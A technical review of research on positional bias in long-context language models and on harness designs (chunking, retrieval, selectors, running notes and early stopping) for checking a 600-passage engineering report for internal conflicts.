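By 2025, some studies had found that models did worse when the relevant text was in the middle of the input, and others had not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the results differed because the studies had filled different shares of the context window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, put a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of the input, and filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window.

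When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models did worst with text in the middle. With longer inputs, they still did better with text at the end, but text at the start no longer had an advantage. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B did best with text at the end and worst with text at the start. An older benchmark, *HELMET* (2024), had similar results. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, its models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with text in the middle than at the start.

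The firm's report would fill about 94 percent of Kimi K2.6's window but only a quarter of GPT 5.6 Sol's. If the pattern held for these models, Kimi K2.6 would be weakest on the first passages and GPT 5.6 Sol on those around number 300. This is very uncertain, because the six models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and only two had windows as large as 128,000 tokens. Later training on long texts may well have changed the pattern, since such training clearly reduced Hunyuan-A13B's weakness in the middle.

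Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects finding a fact or reasoning with it. They wrote two yes-or-no questions for each text, one whose answer was stated in the text and one that required an inference. When a model got the direct question right, it also got the inference right 72 to 82 percent of the time, and position made much less difference. When it got the direct question wrong, it got the inference right only 35 to 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come from failing to find the relevant text.

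### Small effects in real search results

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of those passages matters in practice.

In a controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.7 percent as a single relevant passage moved through five positions among weak distractors. A strong distractor showed a similar pattern, misleading the model more often from either end of the prompt than from the middle. Text at either end therefore has more influence, even when it is misleading.

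The researchers then used real search results and compared several orders, including one that put the top-ranked passages in the positions that worked best for the model. With five passages, Qwen scored 71.7 percent with that order and 71.0 percent with a random one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3 and 74.6 percent. None of the orders gave significantly different results from a random one.

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the mix of good and bad passages at the top of the search results. With the stronger search methods, more than 60 percent of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the first ten, so moving the top results to a better position also moves the distractors. This is probably part of the explanation, but with Qwen, even a perfect search program could have gained at most 2.4 points from reordering, because that was the gap between the best position and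 the average of all five in the controlled test. The study suggests that the order of passages will matter little in a short assembled prompt, but its prompts held only five or ten passages, so the effect could be larger in long ones.

### Training the bias away

One way to remove the bias is to train a model on examples in which the answer's position varies. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) did this early on, with questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why the other passages in the training examples matter too.

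Suppose a model learns to work out which of several passages contains the answer. Let $\pi(j)$ be how often the answer is in slot $j$ during training, $F_1(x)$ the probability that an answer passage looks like $x$, and $F_{0,j}(x)$ the probability that a wrong passage in slot $j$ looks like $x$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal reader scores each slot as

$$\log \pi(j) + \log \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)}$$

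plus a constant that is the same for all slots. Search programs put the most convincing wrong passages first. Say that 60 percent of answer passages closely match the question, compared with 30 percent of the wrong passages in the first slot and 5 percent in the last. A close match in the first slot is then only twice as likely to come from an answer passage as from a wrong one, while in the last slot it is twelve times as likely. A model that trains on search results in their usual order therefore learns, correctly for those examples, to distrust the first slot. If the answer is equally likely to be in any slot and the wrong passages are in random order, both terms stop depending on the slot, and position carries no information.

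Ma and colleagues confirmed the direction of this effect by changing only the order of the training passages. When they trained Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, on correct answers with the wrong passages in search order, its accuracy fell from 62.8 to 53.3 percent at the first position and improved in the middle.

Their own method shuffles the passages and trains the model on its own answers. The model first answers a question with only the answer passage in the prompt, then learns to give the same answer when that passage is placed at random among 19 others. Training Vicuna-7B this way took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics card, and changed only a small set of added weights. The table gives the trained model's accuracy on 735 test questions with two prompts.

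| Vicuna-7B | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| Standard prompt, after | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| Short-answer prompt, before | 54.0 | 46.0 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Short-answer prompt, after | 53.1 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 59.5 |

After training, the dip in the middle is gone and the worst position is clearly better with both prompts. But position still matters. With the standard prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions shrank only from 11.3 points to 10.6, and performance now rises towards the end. Ma and colleagues attribute this remaining slope to the way Vicuna encodes distance.

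Average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position improved in all six models tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. CORD, an earlier method that also trains on reordered passages, gave Vicuna about the same average accuracy, but its accuracy at the worst position was 7.6 points lower on the test questions. The new method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, by 1.5 points. In Vicuna, the causal mask still gave early tokens as much extra attention as before, but the model had learned to put more useful content into its vectors, which outweighed the positional preference.

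These models are fairly old, and only someone who can change the weights can use the method. Someone with access to a model's internal computations can also strengthen attention to certain passages while the model runs. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models. Boosting passages 5 to 25 raised accuracy in the middle, and careful tuning made the accuracy curve nearly flat. Boosting every passage equally could make the curve's U shape slightly deeper.

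### Moving the relevant document to the end

Attention sorting reorders the documents in the prompt without changing the model. The model generates the first token of its answer, and the program adds up that token's attention to each document. The program then moves the documents that received the most attention to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. The original 2023 method repeats this several times.

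Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried to get the same benefit from a single round. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors reviewed. Each prompt had about 28,000 tokens and roughly 166 documents, one of which held the answer. The "corrected" column gives the results of sorting after estimating how much attention each position normally gets and removing that from the scores.

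| Model | No sorting | One round | One round, corrected | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% |

One round was almost enough for the first model because that round already moved the right document very close to the end. The second model has a much stronger bias towards recent text. Correcting for position closed only 37 percent of its gap between one round and five, and that figure may be too high because the researchers chose the settings using the test questions. The correction may fall short because a document far from the end gets too little attention to be reliably distinguished from the rest, while each new round moves it to a place where the model can assess it better.

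Both models are from the Llama 2 generation, and users generally can't get the attention weights of hosted models such as GPT or Claude. The method also assumes that one document matters and the others don't. In the firm's task, every passage matters at some point, and no single order can put all 600 at the end. With a separate prompt for each passage, the firm can always put the one it is checking at the end.

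## How is a prompt assembled for each step through a document?

No single paper defines dynamic prompt assembly. Builders of translation systems, search tools and agents have each developed parts of it, and the procedure below puts those parts together. The harness first splits the document into passages and prepares an index for searching them. It then repeats these steps until it reaches the end:

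1. Take the next passage.
2. Add the adjacent context, meaning the passages just before and after it.
3. Search the rest of the document and add a few distant passages that may bear on the current one.
4. Add the most recent observations and the running notes.
5. Put the parts in order, together with the instructions.
6. Call the model.
7. Store what the model found as a new observation, and update the notes if necessary.
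8. Discard the prompt and move on.

*DelTA* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes probably the closest published procedure, a system that translates a document one sentence at a time. Each prompt contains the previous three sentences with their translations, two more that a model picks from the last 20, summaries of the text so far, and the recorded translations of any names in the current sentence. DelTA can only use earlier sentences, because later ones have no translations yet. The firm's harness has the whole report from the start, so it can also select later passages.

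Other systems build each prompt from fewer parts. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026) describes prompts that contain a question, running notes and the current chunk of the document. Belcak and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. In their single-action version, the model receives the task and a short description of the current state, takes one action and updates the description. The harness then starts a new prompt.

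### A token budget for the firm's report

The table gives one possible prompt for the firm's report. Its numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has shown that they are the best.

| Part | Tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Running notes | 300 | Facts that matter throughout, such as definitions |
| Three distant passages | 1,200 | Text that may conflict with the current passage |
| Ten recent observations | 600 | What the model found at earlier steps |
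| Two neighbours on each side | 1,600 | What "it" or "this figure" refers to |
| Current passage | 400 | The text to check |
| Instructions | 500 | The task and the form of the answer |
| Total | 4,600 | |

The current passage makes up 8.7 percent of this prompt, compared with 0.17 percent of the whole report. That share is about 50 times larger, but it doesn't measure how much the passage influences the output. By the softmax arithmetic, a single token with a logit margin of 5 would get 3.1 percent of a head's attention in this prompt and 0.06 percent in the whole report. A good distractor elsewhere in the prompt could still take most of the head's attention.

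A fixed budget also limits how much history the prompt can include. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a baseline for research agents that keeps as many of the most recent attempts as fit. The paper also describes an alternative that shows the agent a short digest of every attempt and lets it choose which ones to expand until the budget is full. The firm's harness follows the baseline, with ten observations of 60 tokens each.

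Within this budget, the model directly compares the current passage with only seven others. Over all 600 steps, it compares 1,197 pairs of neighbouring passages and at most 1,800 pairs of distant ones, which together make up less than 2 percent of the report's 179,700 pairs. The method can work only if the compared pairs include the ones that conflict.

The harness at least has two chances to put both passages about the bridge in the same prompt, since it may select passage 112 at step 530 or passage 530 at step 112. One selection can happen without the other even if the search scores the pair the same in both directions. For example, passage 112 could be among the three closest matches for passage 530, while several passages about other bridges match passage 112 better than passage 530 does.

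### Where to cut

The firm cuts its report every 400 tokens, which is simple but can separate "the bridge will cost" from "4.2 million euros". *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a fixed cut split the phrase "deep learning" and the model answered "AI learning". The paper's method encodes each sentence together with its neighbours, measures how much the meaning changes from one sentence to the next, and cuts where the change is largest. It then merges small pieces until they approach a set length.

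Headings are an easier solution. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) compared ways of preparing 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers for search. They kept the average passage at about 250 tokens in every version, so only the position of the cuts and the added text varied. Cutting at section boundaries and putting the chain of headings in front of each passage did better than fixed cuts with an introduction written by a model. The gains were 0.022 for Wikipedia and 0.012 for the papers, on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the top ten results cover the evidence.

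The gains are small, and most of the improvement over plain fixed cuts came from where the researchers cut, with the headings adding a little more. As a control, the researchers put headings from other documents in front of the passages. The real headings did better by 0.010 and 0.016, so the extra words alone don't explain the benefit. The firm could easily add a line such as "Bridges > River crossing at the northern bypass > Costs" to every passage.

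There is no agreed length for a passage. *Co-LMLM* (2026) had Gemini annotate documents in chunks of 512 tokens, because annotation quality dropped sharply on longer text. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that uses passages of roughly 500 words, cut only at line breaks. Shorter passages make the search more precise, but they need more steps and more often depend on the passages around them.

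### Why the current passage and the instructions usually go last

One reason to put the current passage after the text it has to be compared with is that the causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. When passage 530 comes after passage 112, the model can take the 4.2 million in passage 112 into account while it processes the 4.6 million in passage 530. In the opposite order, it can only compare the two figures while it processes passage 112 or when it starts its answer.

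The instructions go last mainly because of recency. In the maths tests by Zhang and colleagues, models often did much better when the problem came at the end of the prompt. *Context operations to architecture modelling output from large language models* (2026), a review of such techniques, also includes placing relevant text near the start or end of the context, or close to the query.

The drawback of putting the task after the passages is that the model processes them all before it reaches the task. Briefly stating the task at the start as well solves this and adds only a few dozen tokens, though repeating the question this way helped in only one of the two 2023 tests. Fixed instructions at the start are also easier to cache, which affects the price.

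The order of the parts probably matters much less in a prompt of 4,600 tokens than in a long one. Cuconasu and colleagues found no order of five search results that was significantly better than a random one. Still, putting the task last takes almost no effort.

If the passages stay in their original order, passages 531 and 532 put 800 tokens between the current passage, 530, and the instructions. The harness can instead move the current passage after all four neighbours, but then it has to label them clearly or the text will read in the wrong order. I know of no test that compares these two arrangements directly.

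Labels are useful in any case. *KletterMix* (2026), which covers the translation of English training texts into German, puts markers around the end of the previous translated chunk and around the current source text, which makes the model less likely to copy the earlier text into its output. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026) uses plain headings for the terminology, the summary so far and the preceding chunk. The firm's labels should also include passage numbers, so that people can find any conflict that is reported.

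### Neighbours and overlaps

Fixed neighbours are the simplest choice because they need no search. Wang and colleagues measured what these neighbours contribute by adding DelTA's parts one at a time and having GPT-3.5-Turbo translate English talks into Chinese. They measured quality with COMET, an automatic rating of translations, and consistency as the percentage of repeated names that the model translated the same way as the first time.

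| Parts in the prompt | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Current sentence only | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| + three previous sentences | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| + two selected earlier sentences | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| + summaries in both languages | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| + records of names | 84.7 | 86.4 |

The neighbours accounted for most of the gain in quality, but consistency improved only with the summaries and the records. This makes sense, because a name may last have appeared hundreds of sentences earlier. The selected sentences added little, but DelTA selects them from the previous 20, so this barely tested the use of distant passages. The test set had only about a dozen talks, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

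Neighbouring passages can also have little effect on a model's output. *Doc2FRC* (2026), a paper on document translation, reports that replacing the surrounding text with text from another document, in another language, barely changed one model's output, even though that model had been trained with context. The firm can run the same check by replacing the neighbours of a few dozen passages with random ones. If the observations stay the same, the 1,600 tokens are better used for something else.

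Passages can also overlap instead of being cut cleanly. If each passage repeats the last 50 tokens of the one before, a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. With the neighbouring passages already in the prompt, the overlap gives the model no new text, but it can still help the search, which scores each passage separately.

Neither neighbours nor overlaps could connect passages 112 and 530, which are 418 passages apart.

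### Keyword search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25, the usual method, gives rare words more weight and corrects for passage length. It works well for names and part numbers, since a bridge's name may occur in only a few of the 600 passages.

The strictest form of the harness includes only entries that exactly match terms in the text. The SalamandraTA system receives a glossary for a whole collection of documents, and adds to each chunk's prompt only the entries whose terms occur in that chunk. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* gives dilution as one of the reasons, since a large glossary spreads attention over entries irrelevant to the chunk. DelTA looks up names in the same way.

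However, a list of exact terms can miss some distinctions. *Index-Translate* (2026) describes a text on glacial history in which a chunk-by-chunk system confused an ice age with its individual glacial periods, even though it had a glossary for the full source. This is a single example from the developers of a competing whole-document system.

Keyword search also fails when the query and the passage use different words. In the two collections that Kuehlkamp and colleagues used, BM25 ranked the right passage first for only 36.3 percent of the Wikipedia questions and 22.7 percent of the questions about research papers. The Wikipedia figure is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that shared a four-word phrase with the answer passage. The questions about research papers came from real readers.

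Another difficulty is that the firm, unlike these tests, has no question to use as a search query. The obvious substitute is the current passage, but its 400 tokens may mention a cost, a date, a contractor and a soil survey, each of which could conflict with a different part of the report. Searching separately for each name and figure and then merging the results would probably work better.

In *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), models choose between reading a long text chunk by chunk and searching it by keyword. The firm needs to do both. It has to read every passage because any of them may contain one half of a conflict, and at each step it has to search for the other half.

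### Embedding search

An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness computes the 600 vectors once. At each step, it compares the current passage's vector with the other 599 and takes the closest. This can match "the river crossing" with the bridge's name, but it can match the phrase with nine other bridges just as well, and the similarity score doesn't show whether two passages agree.

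Passages that make sense only together with another passage are even harder to find. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test from Danish and Polish legal texts. In one example, someone asks who pays if a police officer fails to complete training through their own fault. The answer is in a passage about costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) mentions training. The best method ranked the right passage in the top ten for 55 percent of the Danish questions and 59 percent of the Polish ones.

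The researchers removed the questions that a simpler search could answer, and judged about a fifth of a sample to be flawed, so these figures don't describe ordinary legal searches. But engineering reports often use phrases like "the structure described in section 4.2", and the firm has room for only three distant passages, not ten. Such references are easy to detect, so the harness could follow them directly and use part of the available space for the passage they point to.

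The best method in that test was contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage, which the harness adds to the passage before indexing it. Jalocha and Michelsen report that in Anthropic's own tests, the method reduced failures to find the right passage in the top 20 results by 35 percent, or by 49 percent when combined with keyword search.

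Kuehlkamp and colleagues are less enthusiastic. In their tests, passages cut at fixed lengths and given such introductions ranked below plain passages cut at section boundaries. They also cite a study in which added context helped searches across a collection but hurt searches within one document, which is the kind the firm would run.

Searching all 600 passages directly takes so little computation that the firm has no reason to risk choosing a chapter first and then a passage within it. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that this two-stage search lowered their score by 0.033 on Wikipedia and 0.015 on the papers. In the Wikipedia collection, the first stage kept a section with the evidence only 60 to 68 percent of the time, and the second stage could not recover evidence that the first had missed.

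### A trained selector

A trained selector reads the passage and the question together, whereas an embedding model condenses the passage independently of the question. Sheng and colleagues trained a small classifier as a selector, using real pairs of texts and questions as positive examples and unrelated pairs as negative ones. This training probably makes it better at recognising the right subject than at distinguishing between passages on the same subject, such as descriptions of two different bridges.

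QwenLong-CPRS, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QWENLONG-CPRS*, developed at Alibaba, selects individual tokens. Let $X_l$ be the long text, $X_s$ the part to keep, $q$ the question and $Y$ the answer. The aim is to find the selector settings $\phi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X_s \subseteq X_l}\left[\frac{I(Y;\,[X_s, q])}{|X_s|^{\beta}}\right]$$

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much the kept text and the question together reduce the uncertainty about the answer. The denominator penalises length, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the number of tokens kept is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the information. With $\beta = 0.5$, 41 percent more information is enough.

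Shen and colleagues trained the selector, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 126,000 examples with labels for the tokens to keep. This formula describes what they wanted the selector to do, but it would be very hard to calculate for real texts, so the selector learns from the labels instead of by maximising the formula.

The model splits the long text into windows of 8,192 tokens and processes them in parallel, each with the question and an instruction such as "extract sentences that support the answer". Its last seven layers drop the causal mask, so the decision about a token can also depend on what follows it, but not on text in another window. The firm's report would fill 30 windows, and passages 112 and 530 would be in different ones. That is acceptable if passage 530 serves as the question, but a general request to "extract contradictions" would fail.

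The table gives scores for question answering in RULER's 128,000-token inputs, and averages for LongBench, whose texts are much shorter.

| Model and test | Whole input | Embedding search | QwenLong-CPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER | 59.8 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 45.9 | 65.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RULER | 50.6 | 65.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongBench | 31.7 | 18.0 | 35.6 |
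| Qwen2.5-7B, LongBench | 36.7 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, LongBench | 37.9 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

The selector clearly helps with the long inputs and makes little difference to the two Qwen models on the shorter ones. The embedding scores on LongBench look wrong. The search was supposed to collect up to 16,000 tokens, which is most or all of many of these texts, so a loss of 14 points or more is hard to explain. I wouldn't conclude from those rows that embedding search is bad.

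On RULER's simpler tests, which hide short statements in filler, the selector raised all three models' scores to nearly 100 percent. But the instructions for those tests gave the selector the exact wording of the hidden statements, with blanks for the details, and a firm that knew the wording of its conflicts in advance could find them without a language model.

Some of the gains on long inputs are also unrelated to dilution. When Shen and colleagues combined the selector with larger models, the average gain was 54.9 points for models with a window of 32,000 tokens, 21.7 for those with 128,000 and 15.7 for those with a million. Without the selector, the models with small windows never received most of the text, so the selector mainly compensated for truncated input.

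### Selecting whole runs of passages

The methods so far score each passage or token and keep the best. DyCP (Choi, Zhang and Choi, *DYCP*, January 2026) instead keeps unbroken runs of turns. It is designed for long conversations, where a turn is a message and its reply. For each new message, the program computes how similar each earlier turn is to it, converts the scores to standard deviations above or below the average, and subtracts 0.6 from each. It then keeps the run of turns with the highest total, and repeats this step until the best remaining run totals less than 1.

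Suppose three turns in a row are 1.8, 0.4 and 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Subtracting 0.6 from each gives 1.2, −0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 1.9. This total is higher than the first turn's 1.2, so the program keeps all three turns, including the weak one in the middle. The model then gets a connected stretch of conversation instead of two fragments. The program puts all the selected runs into the prompt in their original order, followed by the new message.

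On LoCoMo, a set of conversations averaging 301 turns, this reduced the history from 25,750 tokens to 4,982. With GPT-4o, the answers scored 83.3 out of 100, compared with 75.1 for the full history. GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, with 91.5 and 92.1. Another GPT-4 model graded the answers. With the full history, GPT-4o did worse when the relevant turn came early, but this made hardly any difference for GPT-4.1.

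DyCP found 91 percent of the relevant turns, but only about 10 percent of the turns it selected were relevant. Choi and colleagues conclude that finding all the relevant turns matters more than keeping out irrelevant text. Their evidence is that answers improved when DyCP selected more turns, and got slightly worse when they removed the weakest turns from each run.

Their error analysis complicates that conclusion. When GPT-4o did worse with the selection than with the full history, the most common cause was irrelevant text around the right turns (42 percent of cases). Missing turns caused another 24 percent. In most of the rest, the answer was essentially right, but the grader preferred the one produced from the full history.

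The firm couldn't use these settings unchanged. DyCP kept about a fifth of each conversation, and a fifth of the report is 48,000 tokens, 40 times what the example sets aside for distant passages. A much higher threshold would make the selection short enough, but would also exclude some of the relevant passages that the low threshold lets in. The scores are also relative to the average, so some passages will score high even when nothing in the report is relevant.

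### Asking the model about every block

A harness can also use the language model itself to choose what goes in the prompt. *MoE-Context* (Navale, 2026) divides an agent's context into blocks, such as a message or a file. Before each step, the harness gives the model one block at a time, along with the question, and prompts it to answer yes or no to whether it needs the block. The harness then compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of waiting for a written answer. The chosen blocks appear in full and the others as one-line notes, and the model can request the full text of any shortened block.

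Navale tested this on a laptop with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Each context had 16 blocks and about 3,450 tokens. Eight blocks were settings files with 30 lines each, and eight were test logs. Each of the 120 questions asked for one value from one settings file.

| What the model received | Right block picked | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 blocks | | 93 |
| Only the needed block | | 119 |
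| The model's own choice | 81 | 80 |
| The model's choice, with a trained probe | 111 | 110 |
| The choice of a keyword search | 120 | 119 |

Showing the model only the block it needed nearly eliminated the errors, but in that test Navale's program started with the correct block already identified. When the model had to choose the block itself, it did worse than when it was shown everything, because a wrong choice removes the answer from the prompt.

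Keyword search picked the right block every time, which isn't surprising when the question names the file. Navale then rewrote the questions to name the service but not the file. Keyword search was still perfect, while the model picked the right block 76 times out of 120 without the probe and 103 times with it.

The probe is a linear classifier that takes the model's internal vector and predicts whether the model needs the block. Navale fitted it to 2,400 labelled examples from settings files. On 120 questions about a line in a test log, the model ranked the right block first 61 times without the probe, but only 16 times with it. With the probe, it usually picked a settings file. The probe had evidently learned to recognize useful blocks in the training task, and nothing general about relevance.

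Letting the model request hidden blocks didn't work well either. When the prompt explained that option, the model kept requesting blocks even when the answer was already visible, and accuracy with all blocks visible fell to 44 of 120. But when the needed block was the only hidden one and the model made a request, it named the right block all 72 times.

Navale reports these problems. The study covers one model with 1.7 billion parameters and one family of artificial look-up tasks, without error bars. A larger model would probably choose blocks better, but it might make fewer mistakes with all 16 blocks in view, too. Navale says the fair test would be a task in which the words don't reveal which block matters.

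The firm would also need 359,400 judgments to ask about every other passage at each of the 600 steps, twice the number of pairs in the report. With that many calls, it could have the model check every pair for a conflict instead. A yes-or-no pass makes more sense as a second stage, after keyword and embedding search have reduced the 599 candidates to perhaps 20.

### Leaving out a failed attempt

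Navale also tested how an earlier wrong answer in the context affects the model. When the failed attempt was visible, the model repeated the wrong value in 26 of 30 cases and gave the right one in 3. When the attempt was hidden, the model repeated the wrong value 5 times and gave the right one 16 times.

The five repetitions came from the one-line notes that replaced the hidden attempts. In 13 of the 30 cases, the model had written the wrong value into the note, and all five repetitions were among those 13. When Navale hid the notes as well, the model never repeated the wrong value, but it still got 15 of the 30 answers wrong for other reasons.

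*The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) calls this kind of failure context poisoning and gives an example from a much stronger model. While playing a Pokémon game, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard, an item from a later version of the game. In the firm's harness, a wrong observation such as "bridge costs 4.6 million throughout, no conflict" would go into the next ten prompts, long after the passage that could correct it has dropped out.

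## How are earlier observations carried forward?

The firm's harness puts the ten most recent observations in each prompt. At step 580, these cover passages 570 to 579. Suppose passage 12 states that all costs in the report exclude VAT, and passage 580 gives the cost of a pumping station including VAT. The observation about passage 12 dropped out after step 22, so the model will miss the conflict unless the search selects passage 12.

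A list of recent observations keeps the exact wording of each one, but only for a fixed number of steps. Running notes are a single short text that the model rewrites as it reads, so a fact lasts only as long as the model keeps copying it. The harness can also store every observation outside the prompt and fetch the few that seem relevant to the current passage. All 600 observations, at 60 tokens each, would take 36,000 tokens, far too many for a 4,600-token prompt, so the harness needs a separate search to choose which ones to include.

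### The update rule for running notes

Song, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *MemDuet*, give the update rule in a form that, with steps numbered, reads

$$m_i \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid q,\, c_i,\, m_{i-1}), \qquad |m_i| \le B$$

The model $\pi$ reads the question $q$, the current passage $c_i$ and the old notes $m_{i-1}$, then writes new notes $m_i$ within a budget of $B$ tokens. The harness then discards the old notes, so the model has to write a fact out again at every step to keep it.

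The model uses the question to decide what to keep. *Smooth Reading* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is about the population of the city where the Dutch footballer Foeke Booy was born. The first chunk gives the population of Leeuwarden but doesn't mention Booy. The model records the number anyway because the question is about a population. The next chunk gives Leeuwarden as Booy's birthplace, so the model can then answer.

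The instruction "Check for conflicts" gives the firm's model no such hint, since any figure in the report might conflict with a later one. A budget of 300 tokens also leaves only half a token per passage. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. When Qwen2.5-3B read in chunks with notes instead of in one pass, its score on questions about single documents rose from 24.2 to 31.5, but its score on summaries fell from 30.2 to 21.9. Summarizing requires a little information from every part of the text, as does searching for conflicts.

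### From passage 12 to passage 580

At step 12, the model writes "all costs exclude VAT" in its notes. The prompt for step 580 contains the notes from step 579, so if the model rewrites them at every step, it has to keep this line through 567 rewrites. If it does, the model sees the rule next to the pumping station's cost and can report the conflict, even though the two passages were never in the same prompt.

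The model may also drop or change the VAT line before it reaches passage 580. If passage 300 contains a dozen drainage figures and the notes are already full, the model may drop the line to make room. If passage 340 quotes a contractor's price including VAT, the model may change the line to "costs include VAT". It would then accept the wrong cost in passage 580 and might report correct costs elsewhere as conflicts.

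*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that if a fact stays correct with probability $p$ each time a model interprets it, the probability that it is still correct after $k$ interpretations is $p^k$. Over 567 rewrites, a small difference in $p$ greatly changes the probability that a fact is still correct.

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 567 rewrites | After 45 rewrites |
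|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.3% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 57% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 94% | 99.6% |

The last column assumes chunks of 5,000 tokens, which would divide the report into 48 chunks, with passage 12 in the first and passage 580 in the 47th. Larger chunks give the model fewer chances to lose a fact, but they put more text around each passage. The formula also assumes that every rewrite is equally risky, but a line is probably most at risk when a passage adds many new facts or a fact similar to the one already in that line.

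### MemAgent and MemDuet

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule with a window of about 8,000 tokens, which holds 5,000 tokens of the document and up to 1,024 each for the question, the old notes and the output. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the notes alone. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct final answer and giving equal credit to every rewrite of the notes that led to it.

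MemDuet avoids most of the rewrites. A small model with 2 billion parameters processes four chunks at a time and, given the question and the current notes, marks each one "skip" or "update". The main model, with 7 billion parameters, checks the chunks marked "update" and uses the first one it accepts to rewrite the notes. The small model then marks the later chunks again, because the new notes may have made them more or less useful.

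The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 128 questions, with the needed documents hidden among others. Qwen2.5-7B writes the answer in every row.

| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 52.3 | 32.8 | 1.6 | not tested |
| MemAgent | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemDuet | 87.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 |
| MemDuet without its main training in rewriting notes | not tested | 38.3 | 29.7 | not tested |

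MemAgent is already 29 points ahead at 7,000 tokens, where it reads only two chunks, so much of its advantage must come from training on questions of the same kind as the test. The last row also shows that training matters, since the same procedure does poorly when the main model hasn't learned to write good notes.

The slow decline is better evidence that running notes can last. At 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent rewrites its notes about 700 times. If the whole drop from 81.3 to 71.9 percent came from losing one needed fact, and the facts were spread evenly through the text, the model would lose a given fact about once in 2,800 rewrites. At that rate, the VAT line would have about an 80 percent chance of reaching step 580. But MemAgent is given the question at the start, so this figure is optimistic for the firm.

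MemDuet leads by just five questions at 3.5 million tokens, though it also runs about 50 times as fast. Surprisingly, avoiding rewrites didn't slow its decline. Its score falls 11.7 points from the shortest texts to the longest, compared with 9.4 for MemAgent. One reason may be that, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the small model sometimes skips a chunk with needed evidence, which the main model then can't recover.

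On LongBench v2, a set of more realistic questions with four options each, both systems scored between 25 and 34 percent, hardly better than guessing. Stronger models did much better without special training. With GPT-5.6 models, rewriting the notes at every chunk scored 61.6 percent, and MemDuet's selective method scored 61.0 percent in less than a third of the time. The firm could use the same idea, with a cheap model deciding whether a passage contains anything that belongs in the running notes.

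### Stopping before the end

Once the notes contain the answer, further reading costs money and gives the model more chances to spoil the notes. *The Model Knows When to Stop* describes an early-stopping rule that needs no training. After each chunk, the harness prompts the model for its current answer, based only on the notes. The harness stops reading when the model gives that answer a probability of at least 99.5 percent and the answer has hardly changed over the last three chunks.

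Qwen3.5-397B scored 54.1 percent on the 503 questions of LongBench v2 with this rule and 53.5 percent when it read everything, and the rule halved the number of tokens. Kimi K2.5 was less confident in its answers, so the same threshold saved only 3 percent of its tokens. The paper suggests that reading everything can lower the score because repeated rewriting may disturb a settled answer. That is plausible, but the 0.6-point difference is only three questions.

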